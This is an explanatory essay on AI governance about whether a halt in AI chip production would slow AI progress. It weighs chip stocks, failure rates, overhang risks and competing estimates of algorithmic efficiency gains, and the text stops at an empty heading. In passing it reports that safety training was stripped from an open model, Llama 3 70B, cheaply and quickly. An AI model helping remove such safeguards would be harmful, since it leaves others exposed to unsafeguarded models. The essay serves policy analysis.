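# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the limits of a hardware-only AI pause

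## What a hardware-only pause would freeze

A hardware-only pause is a proposed halt to the production of new AI chips that would not limit AI research or the use of existing chips. Its supporters consider advanced AI a grave danger, and some think it threatens human survival. They target chips because only a handful of companies make them, in large factories that governments can find. The idea gained an audience in 2026, when data centers became an issue in the US midterm elections. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. He takes the results as a sign that Americans want a pause on AI development itself.

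Computing hardware is only one input to AI, however. The methods that turn computation into capable models would keep improving during a halt in chip production, and the main dispute about the policy is how much that matters.

### How chips become capability

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the process that sets those numbers. A computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

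training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

No single chip could do this in a useful time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a specification that the research group Epoch AI uses as its yardstick in *AI Chip Users Documentation*. One H100 at full speed would take about 1,900 years to finish the example above, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with the others before the next training step can begin. Training therefore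 depends on fast links between chips as well as on the number of chips, and developers have usually put the chips for one training run close together.

Inference, the running of a trained model, takes far less computation per answer than training, and separate groups of chips can serve separate users. Inference still contributes to capability, because many models do better when they reason at length or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model compensates with repeated sampling and longer reasoning.

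How good a model is depends on both the amount of compute used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. More compute has consistently produced better models, which is why limiting chips seems like a way to limit AI. Researchers define "effective compute" as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. A halt in chip production affects only physical compute.

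### Why chip factories attract proposals for a pause

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on very few firms. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, with Samsung and Intel some years behind. All three depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the advocacy group PauseAI, puts the price of a lithography machine at about $200 million and notes that the Dutch government already requires permits for EUV exports. In a 2026 op-ed on how a pause could work, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the economist Barry Eichengreen and two Berkeley colleagues also point to severe bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

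The software executive Itay Knaan Harpaz makes the fullest argument for acting on factories alone in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026). Knaan Harpaz argues that nobody can stop the spread of ideas, papers and code, and that a data center is easy to hide. A leading chip factory is hard to hide because it costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and needs ASML's machines. On this view, governments could verify a halt in production but not a promise to keep training runs small.

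Knaan Harpaz's other reason concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trail the best closed models by three to 15 months, depending on the measure, and researchers have stripped the safety training from one of them, Llama 3 70B, in under an hour for less than $2.50. So however careful the leading companies are, anyone can run a similar model without safeguards after a short delay. A chip shortage would lengthen that delay as long as open developers need many chips to catch up, but it would hold them back less each year if the compute needed to match an existing model keeps falling.

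### Three proposals and what they leave running

Knaan Harpaz proposes to stop the production and sale of new AI accelerators (chips specialized for AI work) for data centers that train models. Export controls on EUV equipment and agreements with chipmakers would enforce the halt. Existing chips and cloud services could still be used as they are now, and research would continue. The halt would still be costly because the same chips are used for weather modeling, medical imaging and much other science. Harpaz puts the economic cost in the trillions of dollars. He only sketches the conditions for ending the moratorium, which are a real understanding of how models work inside, weights that resist the removal of safety training, and international agreements with enforcement.

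Krueger's broader proposal is to dismantle the compute supply chain step by step. Governments would close the most advanced factories and get rid of AI chips already in use, compensating companies and buying back unrecorded chips from their owners. Countries would check one another's compliance. Krueger expects consumers to lose little besides AI, arguing that phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

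In November 2026 Krueger and a team of 26 researchers published a plan for what they call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which could run only approved models. A country that stole or smuggled these chips could not use them to train a better model. The plan would also replace existing chips with inference-only ones. Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of the existing chips.

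Hardware with some of these properties already exists. The startup Taalas builds a chip with the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, etched into the silicon. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the chip produces about 16,960 tokens per second, roughly 48 times as many as Nvidia's GPUs, and that any large change to the model requires a new chip. That restriction is a drawback for a company that updates its models every few months, but it is what a hardwired pause would be designed to achieve. The model has only eight billion parameters, so the chip doesn't yet show that the approach works for the largest models. Inference-only chips would also allow some progress to continue, since an approved model that writes good code can help researchers look for better training methods.

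Only Knaan Harpaz's moratorium is strictly a hardware-only pause, because both of Krueger's plans would also take general-purpose chips out of use. The two disagree about how easily governments could find existing chips. Factories are the only practical target if data centers are easy to hide, but if governments can find nearly every chip, they have little reason to leave the existing ones alone. Current ownership supports Krueger's position, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued sales to many small buyers would make it much harder to bring the chips back under control, and recommends that governments start tracking existing chips now.

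### Data center moratoria and caps on training

The best-known pause proposals in American politics target data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on new ones. Such a law would not stop chip factories, and companies could put new chips into existing data centers in place of older ones or send them abroad. Holly Buck, a scholar of environmental policy, argued in a debate covered by Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that a moratorium would change where AI development happens and who gets access to it, without halting it. Aaron Regunberg, a former Rhode Island legislator, replied that a moratorium was never the end goal and is the only leverage the public has. Krueger, who supports a pause, also thinks a data center moratorium falls short.

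A cap on training runs forbids any run above a stated number of FLOP, whichever chips the developer uses. No major jurisdiction has such a cap, but some laws use FLOP thresholds to trigger lesser duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and places extra obligations on its developer. A US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. None of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* surveys imposes any duty on inference. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines FLOP limits with restrictions on research, which no hardware-only proposal includes.

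### The flow of new chips and the stock

A production halt stops new chips from being made but leaves the chip stock, meaning all the AI chips already made and working. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each chip with an H100 by peak 8-bit operations per second. The total is based on sales, so it includes some chips that have since failed or gone out of use. The hardware would draw more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

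The stock is now much larger. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that pace, the January figure would reach about 39 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2027. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is also growing, by about 2.5-fold per year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it builds for Google, or about an eighth of the January stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

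At these rates, a production halt would be severe. If capacity would otherwise have kept growing 2.6-fold per year, a one-year halt would leave the world with 38 percent of the compute it would have had, and a two-year halt would leave it with 15 percent.

The effect on the largest training runs would come later. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. A halt would take away the better chips, but developers could still train for longer, and they could use more chips at once for as long as they could get them from someone else. There are plenty of chips to get, since the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, though their share is growing.

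Existing chips leave room for much larger training runs, as a rough calculation shows. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10^21 operations per second at peak. If a developer used the whole site for 90 days at a third of its peak speed, the run would take nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP, about 15 times as much as Grok 4's. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, the multiple would be closer to eight. Knaan Harpaz argues that a moratorium "caps the frontier" because the scale of training runs plateaus without new hardware, but accepts that existing chips might already suffice for a dangerous run. The scale would eventually plateau, but well above the largest run known in mid-2026.

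If 0.1 percent of the January stock stayed hidden, 15,000 H100-equivalents could escape Krueger's hardwired pause, and the same share of today's stock would be larger. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) estimates that, if nobody actively conceals chips, a pause can be enforced as long as a training run needs more than roughly 10,000. The two figures are uncomfortably close, although the hidden chips would probably belong to many owners in many places.

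### A pause on chips is not a pause on methods

All such thresholds depend on current training methods. Knaan Harpaz dismisses small-scale cheating because frontier training takes clusters of more than 50,000 chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that states will be able to monitor every relevant data center as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000. Better algorithms lower these numbers or yield a more capable model from the same chips, and a hardware-only pause does not stop researchers from finding them. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges this in a list of ways the argument might be wrong. If breakthroughs let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, a production moratorium "becomes irrelevant", and if models keep improving by thinking longer on such hardware, the binding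 constraint may become something no moratorium can control. Knaan Harpaz also responds to the worry about an overhang, in which improvements accumulate during the pause and take effect all at once when it ends, by suggesting that governments could let chip production resume gradually. But this would limit only the supply of new chips, and developers could still use better methods during the pause on the chips they already own. The proposal therefore depends on Knaan Harpaz's belief that hardware is currently the binding constraint.

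## How software gains raise effective compute on a fixed stock of chips

Hardware remains the binding constraint during a production halt only if training methods improve slowly. A short formula shows how much the speed matters:

E(t) = C × a^t

Effective compute is E = C × aᵗ, where C is the physical compute available when chip production stops, t is the number of years since then, and a is the factor by which methods improve each year. If a = 3, the compute needed to train an equally good model falls by two thirds every year. The same chips would provide nine times as much effective compute after two years as at the start, and 243 times as much after five.

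### Growth with and without a freeze

Without a freeze, physical compute would grow too. If training compute grew fivefold per year and better methods multiplied that gain by three, effective compute would grow 15-fold per year. After two years it would be 225 times its starting level, compared with nine times under a freeze.

By that measure the freeze removes nearly all the growth, but it slows capability less, because each doubling of effective compute brings a roughly similar step in capability. It is therefore fairer to count doublings, and a freeze leaves log 3 / log 15, or about 41 percent, of them. Progress that would have taken two years would take almost five.

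Estimates of a differ widely, and the result is sensitive to them, so the table repeats the calculation for slow, moderate and very fast progress. Its last column assumes that training compute would have grown only 2.6-fold per year, the same rate as the world's total computing capacity, because training runs cannot outgrow the chip stock forever.

| Yearly gain from methods (a) | Effective compute after 2 years | After 5 years | Growth left if compute would have grown 5× a year | Growth left if compute would have grown 2.6× a year |
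|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3× | 7.6× | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 9× | 243× | 41% | 53% |
| 60 | 3,600× | about 780 million× | 72% | 81% |

All these figures assume that the freeze does not change a itself. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage might slow them down. Better models might speed them up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, assumes that an AI better than top human experts would do research ten times as fast as one that can only automate software engineering, given the same compute.

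Progress is also uneven, though the formula treats it as smooth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. At a = 3, that one invention equals almost two years of progress, and governments would have little warning of another like it.

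### A fixed compute threshold gets weaker

The same arithmetic applies to laws that limit the size of training runs. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Suppose some dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. A legal run could reach it once methods had improved 100-fold, which takes log 100 / log a years. That is more than 11 years at a = 1.5, about 4.2 years at a = 3, and about 1.1 years at a = 60.

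Governments could lower the limit each year to keep pace, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a frontier run takes 100,000 chips today, an equally capable model would take 10,000 after about two years at a = 3. *Is a pause enforceable?* predicts that enforcement would become unreliable below roughly that number.

The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their peak speed would need about three years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Two years later, at a = 3, the same chips could train an equally good model in four months. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and the treaty's drafters doubt that anyone could monitor them or should try. They propose restricting research largely for this reason.

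Some controls would work better than others as the threshold falls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds that chip tracking and bans on unauthorized transfers remain effective because inspectors follow each chip from the factory onward. Secret factories are not a serious threat today, but less advanced chips may be good enough as the threshold falls, so the survey suggests tracking chipmaking equipment too.

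### Moving chips and training for longer

In practice, C would not stay constant, because developers could get more training compute from the existing chips by using them differently. Each gain of this kind is available only once.

An AI company could get more compute for research from the chips that serve its customers. In Gan's scenario, a company spends half its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. Moving everything to capability research would only double the compute for that research, which at a = 3 gives the same gain as about seven and a half months of better methods. The company would also lose all its revenue.

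Better inference methods would free some of these chips at a lower cost. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that people would still find more efficient ways to run models even if a law forced companies to spend all their compute on customers. If the compute needed per answer fell by two thirds and demand stayed the same, the company in Gan's scenario could serve its customers with 15 percent of its compute instead of 45. It could then increase its capability research by 60 percent. Cheaper answers usually attract more use, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

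Putting more chips into a single run could add much more compute. The largest known data center could support a run about 15 times as large as Grok 4's. Starting from Grok 4's level, a developer with such a site could keep up fivefold yearly growth for about 20 months without new chips. The percentages in the table would apply to the largest runs only after that. A chip halt also would not stop developers from constructing data center buildings. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Meta could fill part of it with chips from its other sites.

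Developers can also train for longer, but this helps only up to a point. If a developer fixes its methods when a run begins, starting earlier gives it more chip time but older methods. For a model due on a given date, effective compute is proportional to L × a^(−L), where L is the length of the run in years. The best length is 1 / ln a, or about 11 months at a = 3. Stretching a 90-day run to 11 months would provide 3.7 times as many FLOP but only about 1.8 times as much effective compute, because the methods would be eight months older.

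### How quickly chips wear out

Wear works in the opposite direction. If a share d of the chips fails for good each year, the formula becomes

E(t) = C × (a × (1 − d))^t

and effective compute shrinks only if d is greater than 1 − 1/a. At a = 3, two thirds of all chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the gains from better methods. At a = 1.5, one third would be enough.

Measured failure rates are mostly well below these levels. The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts first failures among Titan's 19,319 GPUs and finds 1,127 of one main type and 3,093 of the other. Together, these affected about 22 percent of the chips in nearly seven years. Both types often led engineers to replace the GPU, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023).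 GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those near the bottom.

Newer chips seem to fail more often. The journalist Anton Shilov calculates from Meta's figures that about 9 percent of its H100s would fail per year, or about 27 percent in three years, and thinks the rate probably rises with age. At a constant 9 percent and a = 3, the chip stock would provide about 150 times its original effective compute after five years, compared with 243 times if no chips failed.

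IBM's experience looks worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's report that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, often requiring repair by the vendor. Without any repairs, those rates would remove between 22 and 46 percent of the hardware in a year. A 46 percent loss would outweigh slow algorithmic progress (a = 1.5) but not faster progress (a = 3). A halt that also banned replacement chips and boards could therefore shrink the stock much faster than one that allowed repairs.

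Failures also take chips out of service temporarily. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from a cluster of A40, A100 and H100 GPUs to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover for failures. Temporary failures reduce the compute available at any moment, but unlike permanent failures, their effect does not compound from year to year.

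There is little evidence for the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most under heavy use. Sean Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who was quoting an unnamed Google engineer. Titan's record also counts against the claim, though its GPUs were older and did different work. If chips did fail that quickly, a production halt would eliminate nearly the whole stock in three years, however good the methods became.

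Companies often retire chips that still work, so commercial service lives are a poor guide to how quickly chips wear out. Epoch AI finds that recent chip designs stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) recounts that Amazon extended the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in 2020. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the market value of the old one. A freeze would remove this pressure, and owners would have good reason to keep old chips running. If capacity has been growing 2.6-fold per year, more than 60 percent of it would also be less than a year old when the freeze began.

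### Stockpiling before the halt

If a government announced a halt in advance, companies would have time to buy more chips, though how many would depend mainly on factory output. Chip production became a binding constraint on AI in 2026, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Buyers therefore couldn't suddenly get several times the usual number of chips. A year's notice would mostly allow a year of ordinary growth, and that 2.6-fold increase would raise effective compute about as much as ten months of better methods at a = 3. Some of the chips might sit in storage, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, but they could later replace broken ones.

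### When the halt ends

The usual worry about an overhang concerns a pause on AI development while chip production continues. In Gan's model of how this could work, a company's compute doubles every six months, and its research speed rises with the square root of its compute. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. If it stops capability research for the first 12 months and then resumes with all the compute it has gained, it would finish at about month 23 instead of month 30, so the year-long pause would delay the result by only about five months.

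In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought makes this point against Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would pause software progress around 2030 while compute continued to grow. The extra compute, the "tinder" of the title, would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. Such an explosion would therefore run 25 times as fast as without the extra compute if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

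Growing compute could also make a deal collapse sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers in which each must monitor the other for a secret advance. The less time such an advance would take, the more monitoring both sides need, and at some point monitoring costs more than they are willing to pay. Under the paper's assumptions, doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out cooperation from the start, and even halving it would keep cooperation possible for almost 32 months, which is less than the five years Plan A's pause is supposed to last.

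Forethought tentatively prefers the opposite approach, which is to stop building compute and raise capabilities slowly through software. Governments could allow more chips later, but owners would strongly resist destroying data centers and factories they had already built. This difference is the best argument for halting production rather than pausing only software, but it depends on software progress being slow, which a hardware-only pause would not ensure. Forethought concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that gaining capability through more compute is probably safer than through new methods, some of which could make a model's reasoning harder to read.

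A hardware-only pause would build up less unused progress than Plan A, because developers would use most new methods as soon as they found them. The unused progress would mainly be methods that help only in runs too large for the existing stock of chips, and better chip designs. Epoch AI reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent per year since 2023. If designers kept up that pace during a two-year halt, a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much performance when production resumed.

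Even so, the new chips would arrive gradually. If factories restarted by making the same chips at the same volume as in their last year before the halt, they would increase the stock by about 62 percent in the first year, compared with 160 percent in a normal year. Governments could slow this further by raising production quotas in steps, as Knaan Harpaz suggests. They would have to stick to the schedule while companies pressed for more chips, but they would be controlling a few factories rather than millions of chips already in data centers.

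History offers little evidence of overhangs in other technologies. One search of several hundred graphs of technical progress looked for outside interruptions followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as industry turned to the war. Jet engines kept improving in military aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, drivers broke the record repeatedly from 1963 to 1965, though the record never quite returned to its old trend. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition than before it. Temporary bans also tend to stay in place or leave stricter rules behind, and investors and skilled workers may move elsewhere during a ban.

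A reply on the AI Impacts blog objects that AI may differ from most of these technologies, whose main bottleneck was research on the technology itself. AI's main bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause on frontier AI. This is a serious objection to a pause on training, but a weaker one to a halt in chip production, which would keep cheaper chips off the market for as long as it lasted.

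## Statistical estimates of how fast training efficiency improves

How much a halt in chip production would slow AI depends mainly on *a*, the factor by which methods improve each year. Researchers cannot observe *a* directly, so they infer it from the release dates, training compute and performance of existing models. They estimate how much of the improvement over time came from extra compute and credit the remainder to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of progress. The remainder, called "algorithmic progress", also includes gains from better training data.

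In the simplest case, a new model performs as well as one released two years earlier but took a ninth of the compute to train, so efficiency improved threefold per year (a = 3). Real models rarely match this closely, so researchers either fit an equation to many models at once or find the model that took the least compute to train at each level of performance and track how that compute falls over time. The best-known estimates range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold per year.

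### A halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of English text. Their measure of performance was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They began with a known scaling law that links the loss L to the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

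L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms are errors that shrink as the model and its training data grow, at rates set by α and β. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the release date. A newer model is then treated as if it were larger and trained on more data than it actually was. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the two effective amounts.

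The researchers tried about 90 versions of this equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes a about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3; the estimate is usually rounded to 3. Pooling the ten best versions widened the interval for the halving time to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, gives the same central estimate after an update to the data, but with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year.

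Extra compute mattered more than better methods between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, while methods improved about 22,000-fold if the halving trend held throughout. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could not reproduce most of that gain at small scale.

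The estimate that the transformer cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 comes from the same study. It is based on a comparison of 103 transformers with 127 other models, and its 95 percent interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. When the researchers fitted only the other models, the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but was no longer statistically significant.

A more basic problem is that the equation assumes all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests. If companies with better methods also use more data, the equation attributes the gains from those methods to the data and understates progress. If they use less because they are already ahead, it overstates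 progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent per year could be estimated as 16.5 percent or 93 percent.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 study overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that hold methods fixed find that β, which governs the benefit of extra data, is about 0.37, but the 2024 fit put it near 0.04. Estimated progress is inversely proportional to β, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, compute needs would fall by only about 10 percent per year. Whitfill offers this as a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. Ho nevertheless calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal."

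### Many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting text is a narrow test of ability, and most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assigned a capability to each of 179 models and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. A model should score about 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on an easier one. Many models were tested on several benchmarks, so the method can compare an early model with a recent one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The best models improved by 0.55 units per year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

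To separate compute from methods, the researchers assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k from families of models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in scale. They then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the fall is about sixfold per year.

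This sixfold rate is for models that set capability records. The researchers also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size, and found a ninefold fall per year. Record-setting models are not always efficient, since a company can set a record by spending heavily on compute.

The rise in b is the most useful result for estimating the effect of a freeze on chips. It implies that capability would still grow by about 0.3 units per year if training compute stayed constant, a little over half the recorded pace. An advance like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take almost two years instead of one. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units per year, so progress under a freeze might continue at anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of the recorded pace. The calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding new methods at the same rate and that those methods work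 equally well at every scale.

Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold fall per year and LLaMA 3.1 a 20-fold one. If k is small, compute explains little of the improvement, and methods have to explain the rest. The researchers also analyzed their data in other ways, with very different results:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
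|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA families, record-setting models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from LLaMA families, models with the best methods | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models with known compute, record-setting models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Cheapest models at each capability level | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The results differ so much partly because compute and methods improved together. Suppose ln F grows by g every year and b grows by Δb. Capability then rises by k × g + Δb per year, and the data determine only this sum, so a large k with a small Δb fits as well as the reverse. Separating the two requires models that depart from the trend, such as a very large model built with old methods, and companies have little reason to pay for one. Training data also grew, by about 2.5-fold per year according to the *International AI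 Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Ho's latest estimate, in the February 2026 article for Epoch AI, is about 10-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho stresses that this is a rough guess. He tries to include post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length, but companies publish little about how much compute those stages use. Comparing two OpenAI models gives a lower figure. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold per year. A 10-fold rate would also mean a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and the growing scale of training explain much of such a gain, but is not sure they account for all of it.

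A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four earlier results into a lower estimate of about 2.5-fold per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This estimate does not directly correct Ho's, because Tadepalli is mainly interested in how fast the compute needed to run a model falls, and one of the four results leaves out gains that depend on scale. If training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold per year, then under a freeze effective compute would double 36 percent as often at Tadepalli's rate and 59 percent as often at Ho's.

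### The 60-fold estimate

Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty on superintelligence. Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025, with training compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.

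Scher estimated efficiency gains without equations for how compute produces capability. Scher set score levels five points apart and, at each level, kept only the models that reached it with less training compute than every earlier model that had done so. These models form the efficiency frontier for that level, and a line through them on a logarithmic scale shows how fast the minimum compute fell. Of the 51 models that reached a score of 20, eight are on the frontier, which falls 8.6-fold per year.

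The 12 levels with enough data gave rates from 2.1-fold to about 30,000-fold per year, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, choosing the weights by judgment, with less weight on the lowest scores and none on scores of 50 and above, where few models qualify. That average is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Without the level that produced the 30,000-fold rate, a score of 45, the same weights give about 25-fold. After considering other studies, Scher expects progress of about 20-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, so the figure in the title is well above Scher's best guess.

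Earlier work on image recognition had shown that such results depend heavily on the chosen performance level. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify 60 percent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, but for 88 percent it halved about every three weeks. Only recent models reach the top scores, so the trend at that level is based on a few models released over a short period. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that one-month gain would imply a 244-million-fold improvement.

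A critic in the comments on Scher's post blamed the high result on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause, but still thought the drop was large for such a small change in the data.

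The critic also argued that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. Scher agreed that no exact figure deserves confidence, but answered that even the low results were generally above Scher's earlier estimate of threefold. Another reader worried that Artificial Analysis had only estimated the scores of some older models. When Scher used only data from July 2024 onward to avoid most of the estimated scores, the median hardly changed.

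Other objections are harder to answer. Developers can train models specifically for popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data, so newer models may look better than they are. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. In Scher's own spot check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer. Scher thinks this added cost matters little for catastrophic risk because inference is cheap compared with the budgets of many bad actors, and cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each.

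Despite these disputes, the critic and Scher made similar forecasts. The critic predicted that the minimum compute needed to train a model to one particular level of performance would fall about 13-fold over the next year, and Scher predicted 20-fold. Both thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

### Catching up and moving ahead

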